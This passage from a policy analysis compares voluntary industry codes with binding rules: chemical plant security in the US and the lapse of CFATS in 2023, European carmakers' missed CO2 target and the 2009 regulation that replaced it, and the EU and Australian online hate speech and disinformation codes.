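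The outside reviewer, who could be an insurer, a local police officer or a firefighter, confirmed only that the firm had installed the fences, cameras or other measures in its plan. The reviewer did not judge whether the firm had assessed its vulnerabilities properly or whether the measures were enough. The broader Responsible Care audits partly made up for this by looking at the firm's security programme. But according to press accounts that GAO cites, reporters and activists got into chemical plants every year from 2001 to 2005, and some of the plants belonged to association members.

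In October 2002, four months after the code's adoption, the federal officials responsible for homeland security and the environment said that voluntary efforts alone were not sufficient. Many plants did not belong to any association with a security code, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could neither make most of them act nor enter most of them without permission.

By March 2003 the association was itself urging Congress to pass a law creating a national programme that would require chemical facilities to assess and fix their weaknesses, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Chemical industry endorses government plant security reports* (2003) reported. A likely reason is that competitors outside the association could free-ride. Members said they had spent about $2 billion on security by the time of GAO's 2006 report, while those competitors could spend nothing, and an attack on any plant would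 have damaged the whole industry.

Which law Congress passed mattered a good deal. The association sided with Republican leaders, whose drafts put DHS in charge. A Democratic bill from the previous year would have given inspections to the EPA. Of three bills pending in late 2005, two would have let DHS accept industry programmes that met the law's requirements. The third had no such provision. It would have given the EPA the main role and made firms explain why they had not switched to safer designs, a change that some plants would have found costly or impossible.

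Members of Congress had introduced security bills in every Congress since 2001, and none had passed by the end of 2005. The security code may have made legislation seem less urgent, much as the survey experiments on voluntary codes would predict. But the industry itself was asking for a law, so disagreement over its contents seems at least as good an explanation for the delay.

### The federal rules of 2007

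Congress finally gave DHS authority over high-risk chemical plants in a 2006 spending act, and the department issued the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in April 2007. Plants holding dangerous chemicals had to report them. If DHS judged a plant to be high-risk, the owner had to assess its vulnerabilities and write a security plan that met 18 performance standards, such as those on fencing, access and cyber security. Federal inspectors checked the plans, and the department could fine a plant or order it to close. By 2023, about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities were classed as high-risk.

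The American Chemistry Council praised the rule as a complement to what its members had already done voluntarily, according to *Rule Establishes Risk-Based Performance Standards for Security of Chemical Facilities* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2007). The council later claimed in a leaflet, *Chemical Security*, that its security code had "served as a model for state & federal regulatory programs".

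There is some evidence for this. The code and the rule follow the same basic sequence of assessing the site, writing a plan, carrying it out and having an outsider check. According to *CFATS Rulemaking*, from CISA, the DHS agency that ran the scheme, the rule also let some facilities submit an "alternative security program" in place of the standard plan. A member could therefore hope to reuse work it had done under the code.

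But the same sequence appears in other laws. The Maritime Transportation Security Act of 2002 required ports and waterside plants to assess their weaknesses, write security plans and follow them, and another law that year required larger water utilities to assess their weaknesses. DHS could have borrowed the design from either law. The association that wrote the chemical code says it was the model, but the association has an interest in saying so.

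The evidence is better for the maritime law. The Coast Guard formally recognised the security code as an alternative way to meet that law's requirements, which gave the code a status at least as strong as a benchmark's. The code had clearly hardened for the chemical facilities under that law, a small group that GAO put at about 300.

In other respects, the 2007 rule seems to have partly hardened the code into law and partly replaced it. Like the code, it let each plant choose its own measures, and it left room for industry programmes. But it added federal inspectors and penalties, covered firms that had never joined an association, and required plants to check staff against the government's terrorist watchlist, which no private body could have done alone.

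### The lapse of 2023

Congress never made the rules permanent. They were originally due to expire in October 2009, and the House Committee on Homeland Security proposed a bill in 2008 to remove the deadline. Instead, Congress extended the programme four times, according to HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*.

In July 2023 the House passed another extension, for two years, by 409 votes to 1. Senator Rand Paul then blocked quick passage in the Senate, which left for its summer break (Axios, 2023). The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July. Paul objected that the rules burdened small firms and duplicated other requirements, according to 3E, a news and data service on chemical regulation. Eric Byer, who leads the distributors' association, told 3E that one senator had held up the bill for "unrelated policy purposes".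 The rules lapsed even though the House and the industry they regulated overwhelmingly supported them.

The industry soon asked for them back. That November, the American Chemistry Council's paid article *Congress must act on chemical security before terrorists do* (2023) called on Congress to restore the programme and stressed that no other scheme let companies check workers against the terrorist database. In June 2024, a proposed House amendment would have set aside $70 million to run it. Byer's association worked with Representative Laurel Lee on another amendment, which would have revived the programme through the annual defence bill. Neither amendment restored the programme.

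The federal chemical security programme was still out of force in September 2026, when GAO published *Chemical Security*, a review of the aftermath. The text of the rules remains in the online federal code (eCFR's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*), but CISA can no longer enforce them. High-risk plants now decide for themselves what security they need, unless another law, such as the maritime security law, applies to them.

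CISA offers free help through a voluntary programme called ChemLock, but it has cut back most of the on-site assessments. The number of active CISA staff working on chemical security fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later. Company representatives told GAO that they no longer knew whom to call.

Nobody has measured how much security has suffered since the lapse. CISA has not assessed the effects, and it no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that GAO could review. Officials said that inspections used to find problems such as unmonitored intrusion alarms and missing background checks. Plants had these failures under a binding rule, so it seems unlikely that every plant has kept up its standards without one.

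The security code is still mandatory for members of the American Chemistry Council, which updated it in 2021 to put more emphasis on cyber security. According to the Council's *Responsible Care Security Code*, DHS recognises the code as a qualified anti-terrorism technology under the SAFETY Act, a 2002 law that limits liability after a terrorist attack. This recognition is a kind of safe harbour, and it did not depend on the 2007 rules.

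The code cannot replace the watchlist checks, because only the government has the list. When the rules lapsed, CISA was continuously checking about 500,000 people for roughly a dollar per person per year, and the programme had found 13 people on the list. The associations and companies GAO interviewed all named the loss of these checks as their biggest security problem. GAO recommended that CISA find a way for firms to have staff checked voluntarily and ask Congress for new powers if it needed them. DHS rejected the recommendation in August 2026, citing legal, privacy and resource concerns.

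## European carmakers' promise to cut carbon dioxide

European carmakers set a numerical target for cutting emissions, which Responsible Care's pollution code had not done. In July 1998 their trade body, the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA), promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of its members' new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, 25 per cent below the 1995 average of about 186 grams. The Japanese and Korean associations made the same promise for 2009. Together the three groups sold about 90 per cent of the EU's new cars, according to DieselNet's *EU*, a reference page on the agreements. All three missed the target, and a binding regulation replaced their promises.

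### How the carmakers came to volunteer

The carmakers did not want a target of 140 grams, and at first they were reluctant to make any EU-wide agreement. Milor (2025), in *Beyond Voluntary*, reconstructed the negotiations from the papers of ACEA and the French carmaker PSA. EU environment ministers had settled on 120 grams by 2005, or 2010 at the latest, and in 1996 the European Commission asked ACEA for an offer. ACEA's president asked whether it would be better to keep to national agreements. In 1997 ACEA offered 155 grams by 2005, measured with a test that the EU was replacing, which was equivalent to about 169 grams on the new test. The Commission dismissed the offer as "business as usual".

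The threat of a law changed the carmakers' minds. At a workshop in Strasbourg in February 1998, the Commission presented ideas for a directive that included financial penalties and even trade bans. It also said it would accept no target weaker than 140 grams on the new test. A directive would have gone through the European Parliament, where the carmakers expected demands for about 90 grams. Three weeks after the workshop, ACEA offered 140 grams.

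This fits the model by Maxwell and colleagues, and the firms' own papers record the motive. The papers also show that the Commission's industry department, which the model leaves out, wanted an agreement partly to keep the Parliament and the environment department away from car policy. However, Milor had only the industry's side of the correspondence, and the officials' motives may look different once the public archives open.

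ACEA's text described the commitment as a "complete and sufficient substitute" for new regulation of carbon dioxide, as long as members honoured it. If they did not, the Commission would legislate. PSA took this seriously and warned in an internal document that if ACEA failed through bad faith, the Commission would at once propose binding measures, whose texts were ready. Environmental groups, however, believed the Commission had prepared nothing.

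The EU might not have passed a law even without the agreement. EU governments had rejected proposals for carbon-related taxes on motoring in 1992 and 1995, and the environment department admitted it was having difficulty writing a directive. Still, once the agreement was in place, the Commission did not announce binding limits until 2007.

The Japanese and Korean associations' commitments were even less voluntary. They wanted to promise a 25 per cent cut, which would have left them above 140 grams because they started from a higher level. The Commission told them to accept 140 or face a directive.

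### An interim target that hid the problem

ACEA's average was already down to 178 grams when it made the promise in 1998. It also accepted an interim target of 165 to 170 grams for 2003. The Japanese association had a slightly wider range for the same year, and the Korean association had until 2004. DieselNet gives these averages, in grams per kilometre, with a small adjustment for a change in the test procedure:

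| Year | European (ACEA) | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 169.2 | 179.6 | 184.2 |
| 2001 | 167.0 | 176.6 | 185.5 |
| 2002 | 164.4 | 173.7 | 183.5 |
| 2003 | 162.5 | 172.0 | 178.7 |
| 2004 | 160.7 | 169.7 | 167.5 |
| 2005 | 160.0 | 166.2 | 166.6 |
| 2006 | 159.7 | 161.4 | 164.3 |
| 2007 | 157.0 | 159.5 | 161.1 |
| 2008 | 152.3 | 153.7 | 151.5 |
| 2009 | 145.1 | 142.6 | 141.8 |

All three associations met their interim targets, and ACEA beat its own, but ACEA's target was easy. A steady cut from 186 grams in 1995 to 140 in 2008 would have reached about 158 in 2003, well below the 165 to 170 that ACEA had agreed to. ACEA's target left more than half of the total cut for the last five of the thirteen years.

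By 2003, ACEA was cutting emissions too slowly to meet its target. It needed to cut 4.5 grams a year from then on, but had managed only about 2.2 a year since 2000. Progress then nearly stopped, with a fall of less than 3 grams in the three years to 2006. Over the same period, the Japanese average fell by more than 10 grams and the Korean by more than 14, in the same market and with the same fuel prices and taxes. The Japanese and Korean carmakers had started with dirtier fleets and so probably had easier cuts left to make, but conditions in Europe can't fully explain ACEA's slowdown.

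In 2005 Transport & Environment, a federation of environmental groups, called the results disappointing and asked lawmakers to take charge. By 2006 ACEA needed to cut emissions by nearly 20 grams per kilometre in two years to meet its 2008 target. Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) dates the general recognition of failure to 2006 and credits that recognition with inspiring the binding targets. ACEA's members missed the 2008 target by 12 grams per kilometre, having made a little under three quarters of the cut they had promised.

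### No company had a target of its own

The promise bound the carmakers' association, ACEA, but no single carmaker had to reach 140 grams or any other figure. The data ACEA gave the Commission were totals for its whole membership.

It was hard to decide how to divide the work because the members made very different cars. Industry figures compiled in 1998 put Fiat's average at 169 grams and Daimler-Benz's at 227. A common target of 140 would require Fiat to cut 17 per cent and Daimler-Benz 38 per cent. An equal cut of 25 per cent would bring Fiat down to 127 and Daimler-Benz to 170. *Transparency Issues with ACEA Agreement*, a World Resources Institute analysis for investors, found that BMW and DaimlerChrysler would do best under equal percentage cuts and Fiat and PSA under a common target. Investors could not tell which to expect. Only BMW's annual report for 2003 set out a strategy for reducing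 the company's emissions.

Milor finds that the carmakers did not divide the 1998 target among themselves, though many people assumed they had secretly done so, as they had for their weaker 1997 offer. The makers of smaller cars refused to go below 140 grams to make room for the German luxury brands and Volvo. The Commission's competition department had also made clear that a deal to divide the target would be illegal. The companies did not want to publish individual results either. An internal paper called doing so "dangerous" because it would help officials draft a law with separate targets for different types of car.

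The result was close to ideal for free riders. If a company with a tenth of ACEA's sales cut its average by 10 grams, the association's average would fall by 1 gram. The company would bear the whole cost, its rivals would share the credit, and outsiders could not tell which company had made the cut. Maxwell and colleagues wanted competition authorities to let firms coordinate on cutting pollution, and this case partly supports that advice. But the members disagreed so sharply that they might not have agreed on how to divide the cuts even if the law had allowed it.

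### What the 2009 regulation kept and what it added

The Commission announced in February 2007 that it would propose binding limits. It noted the carmakers' progress towards 140 grams and said only that the EU would miss its own goal of 120 grams by 2012 without further measures. The Commission probably had other reasons to act besides the broken promise. A month earlier it had proposed that the EU cut its total greenhouse gas emissions by at least 20 per cent by 2020, and road transport emissions were still rising.

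Parliament and governments reached a deal in December 2008, before the final year's results were in, and adopted the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) the following April. The regulation replaced the voluntary commitments rather than hardening them into law, but it kept much of their design. It still measured emissions in grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, averaged over new cars and recorded in the same laboratory test. The main target still concerned vehicle technology, and the regulation covered only newly registered cars. The preamble gives consistency with the voluntary commitments as the reason for both choices. The regulation also kept the 120-gram goal. Engine technology was to bring the average down to 130 grams, and better tyres, biofuels and other measures were to cut the remaining 10.

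The law's largest change was to give every carmaker its own target. The formula allowed makers of heavier cars higher emissions, which settled a dispute that ACEA's members had avoided. Companies could still form a pool to meet their targets jointly, but they had to do so openly, admit others on reasonable terms and limit the information they exchanged. Every October, the Commission had to publish each manufacturer's target and result by name.

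A company that missed its target also had to pay. Up to 2018, the charge for each new car was 5 euros for the first gram over the target, 15 for the second, 25 for the third and 95 for each one after that. From 2019, every gram cost 95 euros. A company that sold a million cars and was 5 grams over would have owed 235 million euros in 2015 and 475 million in 2019.

The carmakers won some concessions. Lawmakers phased in the target to suit the industry's production cycles, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Emission performance standards for new passenger cars* (2009). Only 65 per cent of a company's new cars counted towards the target in 2012, rising to all of them from 2015. A car emitting less than 50 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre at first counted as 3.5 cars, which lowered its maker's average. Manufacturers with low sales could apply for easier targets.

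The new target of 130 grams was also less demanding than it looked. It was 10 grams lower than the voluntary target, but it did not apply in full until seven years after ACEA's deadline. New cars averaged 145.7 grams in 2009, so reaching 130 by 2015 required a fall of about 2.6 grams a year, half the pace of the previous three years. The regulation's main advantage over the commitment was that it was enforceable. It also set a much harder target of 95 grams from 2020.

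### What made emissions fall faster

Emissions from new cars fell nearly three times as fast once a law was in prospect. The average for the whole EU market dropped by 1.8 grams a year from 2000 to 2006 and by 5.2 grams a year from 2006 to 2009. No company could be fined for its emissions before 2012, so if the law caused the change, it was because carmakers were preparing for it. That is plausible, since a new model takes years to develop and the companies knew roughly what the law would require.

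During 2008 carmakers brought out fuel-saving ranges such as Volkswagen's BlueMotion and Ford's Econetic. Even Transport & Environment, which had campaigned for the law, attributes these to record oil prices and new carbon-based car taxes as well as to the coming regulation. DieselNet puts part of the 5 per cent drop in 2009 down to the recession, but the recession is a weaker explanation for 2008, when sales in the fifteen older member states were less than 7 per cent below their ten-year average. The law, the record oil prices and the new taxes all came within about two years of each other, so the yearly averages can't show how much each contributed.

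The voluntary commitment does not deserve all the credit for the earlier progress either, because some of it came from a shift to diesel. ACEA's diesel cars averaged 154 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre in 2003 and its petrol cars 171, so selling more diesels lowered the average even if neither type improved. DieselNet considers the agreements an important cause of that shift. The shift was a legitimate way to meet a carbon dioxide target, but the commitments covered no other greenhouse gas.

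All of these figures also share a further problem, because they come from laboratory tests. The 2009 regulation required the Commission to review the test so that it would reflect "the real CO2 emissions behaviour of cars", so lawmakers evidently had doubts about it. A constant gap between test and road emissions would not affect the trend much, but a growing gap would exaggerate the fall. If, for illustration, cars emitted 10 per cent more on the road than in the test in 2000 and 20 per cent more in 2009, the 26-gram fall in the official average would have been only about 15 grams on the road. Fines give a company a stronger reason to do well in the test, and building a cleaner car is not always the cheapest way to do that. The voluntary commitment had the same weakness, but less money depended on the result.

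### The binding targets since

Lawmakers first made the targets stricter. A later law required cuts of 15 per cent by 2025 and 37.5 per cent by 2030, compared with 2021, as Transport & Environment reported while the bill was before the European Parliament. In 2023 the EU raised the 2030 figure for cars to 55 per cent and set a target of 100 per cent for 2035, in effect ending sales of new petrol and diesel cars. The Parliament passed this by 340 votes to 279, according to its *Fit for 55*.

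The EU began loosening the law in 2025, when an amendment let carmakers meet that year's target on average over 2025 to 2027. A company that missed the target in the first year could therefore make up for it later. The fines stayed, but the text published by the Council of the EU bases them on the three-year average.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed lowering the 2035 reduction target from 100 to 90 per cent. Carmakers would have to compensate for the remaining 10 per cent with credits for low-carbon steel or sustainable fuels, according to the European Parliament's *CO2 emission performance standards for new light duty vehicles and vehicle labelling*. The ICCT, a clean transport research institute, estimated in its statement *Proposal to weaken CO2 standards could delay EV progress in Europe* that the change would add at least a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

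The proposal became weaker during 2026. In June, seven governments urged the Commission to keep the existing rules (Euronews, *Seven EU countries push Brussels to stick to car emission rules*, 2026), but in October France and Germany agreed on a compromise. The Parliament's environment committee then went further in the carmakers' favour, according to Leroy (2026), in *Industrie automobile*. On 4 November it voted by 48 to 30 for a target of 87.5 per cent (The Brussels Times, *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure*, 2026). By 7 December there were plans to drop the duty to compensate for the last 10 per cent, according to Euronews' *EU moves to water down car emissions rules after Franco-German push* (2026).

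A binding target can evidently be weakened considerably in three years when the industry and large governments want it to be. But the carmakers had to win this change in public, through proposals and recorded votes, whereas they could miss the 1998 target without a vote or a fine. Even a cut of 87.5 per cent would limit new cars to an eighth of 2021 emissions, far below anything ACEA ever volunteered. The full Parliament was due to vote on its negotiating position in December 2026, and the legal target for 2035 remains a 100 per cent cut until a new regulation passes.

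## Europe's codes on hate speech and disinformation online

When European carmakers missed their target for carbon dioxide emissions, the EU replaced their voluntary commitment with a regulation. Social media companies signed a code on illegal hate speech in 2016 and another on disinformation in 2018, and by 2022 the European Commission had found fault with the results of both. That year the EU passed the Digital Services Act, but it kept the two codes and gave them a role under the new law.

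### A promise to review hate speech within a day

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed on the hate speech code with the Commission in May 2016. They mainly promised to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and remove whatever broke the law. Eight more services joined over the next six years, including Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn, according to the Commission's page *The EU Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*.

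The code was short and had no legal force. It covered only hatred based on race, religion or ethnicity (Griffin, 2024, *Codes of Conduct in the Digital Services Act*). Griffin describes the early platform codes as a response to European politicians, who had told the companies to act voluntarily or face stricter laws. Germany passed its own stricter law in 2017 anyway.

The monitoring was better than for most voluntary codes. Civil society groups in different countries reported posts to the companies and recorded what happened to them, EUbusiness explains, whereas members of Responsible Care had for years assessed their own compliance. Michalon (2025), in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, describes how the groups also came to criticise the monitoring and took a larger part in it.

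Results under the EU's code of conduct on illegal online hate speech peaked in 2020, when Věra Jourová, the Commission vice-president responsible, called the code a "success story" (EU Reporter's *Commission publishes EU Code of Conduct on countering illegal #HateSpeech online* (2020)). They then got worse, according to the Commission's *EU Code of Conduct against online hate speech* (2022) and its factsheet *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022). The latest figures come from Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct*.

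| Monitoring round | Reports reviewed within 24 hours | Reported posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 90.4% | 71% |
| 2021 | 81% | 62.5% |
| 2022 | 64.4% | 63.6% |
| 2025 (new method) | 57.7% | 60.6% |

The removal rate is hard to interpret because companies may rightly leave up posts that are legal. Review speed is a better test. The share of reports reviewed within 24 hours fell by 26 percentage points in two years, and TikTok was the only company that got faster in 2022. The companies as a group still kept their promise despite this decline, because they had promised only to review "most" reports that quickly, which means anything over half.

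### A menu of promises on disinformation

Disinformation is a harder subject for a code because most false statements are legal, so the companies could not just promise to take them down. Instead, they promised to keep advertising money away from people who spread disinformation, to label political advertisements, to act against fake accounts and to work with researchers and fact-checkers.

The European Commission reviewed the 2018 code, found shortcomings and published detailed guidance in May 2021 on how to fix them. In June 2022, 34 signatories, including platforms, advertising bodies, fact-checkers and campaign groups, presented a stronger version with 44 commitments, divided into 128 specific measures. The Commission describes the code as the signatories' own work, but Griffin reports a general understanding that the Commission would not have accepted a text that fell short of its expectations.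 Each signatory could still choose which commitments to accept.

Platforms reported on their own progress under this code. Nine academics reviewed the first reports, from early 2023, and found that 55 per cent of the answers to qualitative questions were missing or incomplete, according to The Journal's *Major internet companies not doing enough to combat misinformation, report finds*. The European Digital Media Observatory, a network of research institutions, looked at the first half of 2024 and found a "clear gap" in the performance of Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews. These findings concern whether the companies did what they promised, not whether people in Europe saw less disinformation as a result.

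Twitter, now X, left the disinformation code in May 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. Jourová replied that the code was voluntary but that Twitter had "attracted a lot of attention" by leaving. She said the Commission would check the company's compliance with EU law "vigorously and urgently".

### What the Digital Services Act added

The Act's heaviest duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, they must assess every year the "systemic risks" their services create, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks through "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures.

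Article 35 lists eleven kinds of measures a platform might take, such as changing its design, testing its algorithms or handling reports of hate speech faster. One is working with other platforms through a code of conduct. The measures are suggestions, so the article does not oblige anyone to join a code.

Article 45 requires the Commission and a board of national regulators to encourage voluntary codes, to aim for codes with measurable indicators and regular reports, and to publish their conclusions on whether each code is working. When several of the largest platforms share a serious risk, the Commission can invite them to help write a code. The article provides only a mild remedy if signatories systematically ignore a code. The Commission and the board "may invite" them to take the necessary action.

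The yearly audit under Article 37 is a stronger constraint. Each of the largest platforms must pay an independent auditor to check whether it has met its duties under the Act and any commitments it made under a code. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. After either of the last two, the platform has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or to justify not doing so. Platforms must publish every audit report within three months of receiving it, though they can leave out confidential information.

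The preamble to the Digital Services Act, as published by the Council of the EU, treats codes as benchmarks, but joining one does not create a presumption that a platform complies with the Act. If a platform declines the Commission's invitation to join and does so "without proper explanations", regulators can take the refusal into account when they decide whether it has broken the law.

Griffin suggests another reason why the codes feature so heavily in the Act. European leaders wanted to pass it quickly, and where they lacked the time or will to agree on detailed rules, they could look active by promising future codes instead.

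### One promise, with and without a signature

The Commission and the board endorsed the revised hate speech code in January 2025. A signatory platform must review at least half of the reports it gets from approved monitoring organisations within 24 hours, and make its best efforts to review two thirds, according to Inside Global Tech's *Introduction of the Revised Code of Conduct and the Digital Services Act* (2025).

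Suppose one of the largest platforms receives 1,000 of these reports and reviews only 400 in time. Under the 2016 code, the Commission would have published the poor result and the company would have faced brief embarrassment. Now the auditor should also find that the platform has broken its commitment, and the platform has to respond publicly. The Commission can treat the failure as a sign that the platform is not doing enough about hate speech under Article 35. A breach of the Act can lead to a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026).

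The fine would be for breaking Article 35, not for missing the 50 per cent target, so the platform could still argue that its other measures against hate speech were good enough.

A platform of the same size that had not signed the code would not break a commitment by reviewing only 400 of 1,000 reports. But it would still have to assess the risk of illegal hate speech, take effective measures against it and pay for an audit of both. Since Article 35 mentions the speed of handling such reports, the platform would probably struggle to defend a slow system.

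It is less clear how much more a non-signatory has to prove. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* argues that a platform outside a code must show that its own measures are at least as effective as the code's. That goes further than the Act, which requires measures to be effective but doesn't make the code the minimum. In practice, a regulator may well treat the code as the minimum anyway.

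Little changed for smaller signatories. Five of the hate speech code's twelve signatories, including Twitch and Dailymotion, are below the threshold of 45 million users, so Article 35 and the audit do not apply to them.

### What platforms dropped before the audits began

X signed the revised hate speech code, along with Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and eight other services (Euronews, 2025). It did not return to the disinformation code. In October 2024, the signatories of that code asked for it to be recognised under the Act, and the Commission and the board agreed on 13 February 2025 (Hermanns, 2025, *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*). Recognition took effect on 1 July.

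In January 2025, with audits approaching, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok revised the lists of measures they accepted. Democracy Reporting International, a campaign group that has signed the code, compared the new lists for eleven services with those from 2022. It found that, of 132 available measures, the average service had accepted 77 in 2022 and 53 in 2025, a fall of 31 per cent.

The cuts were uneven. LinkedIn cut its measures from 99 to 47, while Facebook went from 112 to 96. Measures to support fact-checkers fell by 64 per cent on average, and Google Search and YouTube dropped all of theirs. TikTok kept some on condition that similar services did the same, a reasonable condition for a company worried about free riders.

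Some of these withdrawals look like a direct response to the audit. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" as a reason for leaving several commitments and complained that terms such as "media literacy" were too vague. It had accepted the same terms in 2022, when no auditor was going to check its compliance. LinkedIn also called fact-checking measures unnecessary for a service with its level of risk, although in its 2024 risk assessment it had rated election-related risks as high and listed work with external fact-checkers among its precautions.

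Other reasons probably mattered too. Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped the measures on political advertising, saying that they did not allow such advertisements or soon would not. All the platforms withdrew from a commitment to fund an independent body that would vet researchers' requests for data. That commitment may have been partly redundant, because the Act had already given national regulators the job of vetting researchers. American politics, a more obvious possible reason, does not easily explain which companies dropped their European fact-checking measures. Microsoft and Google dropped theirs, while Facebook and Instagram kept nearly all of theirs for the time being, even though Mark Zuckerberg announced on 7 January that Meta would end fact-checking in the United States.

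### The first reports under the Act

The platforms published their first disinformation reports under the new status in March 2026, covering July to December 2025. According to the Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), the reports included chapters on the war in Ukraine and on elections. A study published that July, *Accountability in name only*, surveyed expert fact-checkers in 21 EU countries and found that they remained peripheral and had little insight into how their work affected the platforms' decisions, despite the companies' promises.

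The first hate speech results followed in April. Monitoring organisations from 24 countries had sent 3,356 reports between early November and mid-December 2025. Together, the platforms tested reviewed 57.7 per cent of these within 24 hours, meeting their firm commitment of half but missing the target of two thirds. The Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) warns against comparing this with earlier rounds, because the method had changed a great deal. Every company tested except X disputed a significant share of the cases or classed them as errors, and many of the errors seem to have come from organisations using the wrong reporting channel.

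So the figures can't show whether legal backing made platforms faster or slower. The current code, which auditors check, sets a target of reviewing half of reports within a day, down from the nine in ten that the companies managed in 2020 under a code with no legal force.

The European Commission does not appear to have based any of its prominent enforcement decisions on a broken code commitment. In 2026 it fined the marketplace AliExpress 550 million euros over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) identifies children's safety and addictive design as the main themes of that year's cases. In November the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok's "For You" feed, according to EU DisinfoLab's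 *Disinfo Update* (2026).

The case of X comes closest to showing a code hardening into law. Seven months after X left the disinformation code, the Commission opened proceedings that covered, among other things, whether its user-written Community Notes worked well enough against manipulation. This was largely what Jourová had threatened. But the Commission fined X 120 million euros in December 2025 for misleading blue ticks, a deficient archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers. All three breached duties in the Digital Services Act itself, so the Commission did not need a code to punish them.

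### Whether this counts as hardening

Griffin makes the best case that the codes have hardened. She argues that they are binding in practice for the largest platforms and that taking part is "all but inescapable", because joining is the easiest way to show compliance with a vague duty, refusing attracts scrutiny, and a bad audit creates legal risk. A platform that has broken the Act can also offer to join a code as part of its plan to fix the breach. The codes also make the law more specific. The Act does not define disinformation risks in any detail, and Stanislav Matejka, a media regulator interviewed for Jahangir's *The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), expected the code's concrete measures to help the Commission judge each platform.

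However, Griffin wrote in 2024, before the platforms revised their lists. She explains why a company would want to be a signatory, but not why it would accept many commitments once it had signed. In January 2025 the companies kept their signatory status while dropping a third of what they had agreed to. Any signatory can also leave, as X did. According to the Act's preamble, public oversight "should not impair the voluntary nature" of the codes.

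Both codes have hardened, but their legal backing covers only the commitments each company chose to make, and the prospect of that backing seems to have led some companies to commit to less. Carmakers could not reduce their obligations this way under the 2009 regulation, because it set every company's target by formula. The EU has since made a code for general-purpose AI models that companies can also choose to sign.

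EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels research group, thinks the disinformation code was a mistake from the start. In July 2026 it argued that the code risked wasting political capital and civil society's resources, both badly needed to enforce the Act. The group objected that the code has no sanctions for signatories that break their promises and never defines success. Counting labels, deleted posts and banned accounts measures a platform's activity, but the aim is to reduce the reach, income and influence of those who spread disinformation. The group also noted that the board of national regulators had not mentioned the code at its latest meeting.

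The second complaint is hard to answer. The first is a little overstated, given the audits and the possibility of a fine under Article 35, but audits have limits. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI Consulting, the auditor of the pornography site Pornhub, has found it non-compliant on protecting minors two years running, and the site still refuses to introduce age checks across its service. That case involved a duty in the Act, and a platform may worry even less about a poor audit result on a voluntary commitment.

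It is harder to judge whether the code drew effort away from enforcement, since nobody knows what officials and campaigners would have done with the time. Some of the work was useful. According to Democracy Reporting International, only the code's reports gave figures on how many researchers had asked platforms for public data under the Act and how many the platforms had turned down. The Commission also continues to back the code, and in October 2026 it invited QuotaClimat, a French group that works on climate information, to sign (Torrente (2026), in *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*).

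But the Commission can also issue its own guidelines under Article 35 on how to reduce a particular risk, and these need nobody's signature. It issued guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and by the end of 2026 most companies were comparing their practices with them in their risk reports, Scott and Jahangir found. Guidelines aren't binding either, as Pornhub's refusal suggests, but platforms can't strike out the parts they dislike.

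### Objections from Washington

American politicians attack the system as censorship. On 14 February 2025, the day after the Commission endorsed the disinformation code, Vice President JD Vance told the Munich Security Conference that entrenched interests were hiding behind "ugly Soviet-era words" such as misinformation. That July, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee argued in a report, *The Foreign Censorship Threat*, that the Act pushes platforms to change their rules worldwide and so limits what Americans can say. In December 2025 the State Department announced visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Act, and on four campaigners against online hate and disinformation.

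The objection is strongest for disinformation, where much of the speech is legal. Some Europeans share part of the objection. Griffin worries that companies and unelected officials are using private negotiations to settle contested questions about speech that a legislature should settle in public. Defenders of the code told Jahangir that it addresses risks created by the platforms' own systems and does not require anyone to remove content.

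But the platforms abandoned many measures just before the code took effect, which would have been harder if it were as coercive as its American critics believe. The critics could fairly reply that the real pressure comes from Article 35, with or without a code, but that is an objection to the law rather than the code.

### Australia's two kinds of code

Australia made one set of online codes properly enforceable but failed to do so for another. Under its Online Safety Act of 2021, industry associations draft codes on the most harmful material, such as child sexual abuse and terrorist content. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registers a code only if it adequately protects the public. A registered code covers every company in that part of the industry, including those that didn't help write it. The regulator can order a company to comply and seek large civil penalties if it doesn't.

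Australia's regulator can also write the rules itself when the industry's draft is too weak. In 2023 it registered six codes and rejected two, which covered messaging and file storage among other services. It replaced those two with binding standards that took effect in December 2024. An Australian company therefore cannot avoid strong commitments by leaving the code or drafting a weak one, but a platform in the EU still can.

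Australia's code on misinformation, by contrast, has remained voluntary. DIGI, the trade association for large platforms, has run it since February 2021. In 2024 the government proposed a bill that would have let the media regulator register and enforce codes on misinformation, and impose standards if the codes failed. The bill passed the lower house but met fierce opposition over free speech, and the government withdrew it in November 2024 because it could not get it through the Senate.

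Both cases involved the same industry, country and general design, so the subject of the codes probably explains the difference. Few politicians will defend child abuse material, but many will defend the right to say things that a regulator considers false. Europe's experience supports this, since X signed the code on illegal hate speech but stayed out of the one on disinformation.

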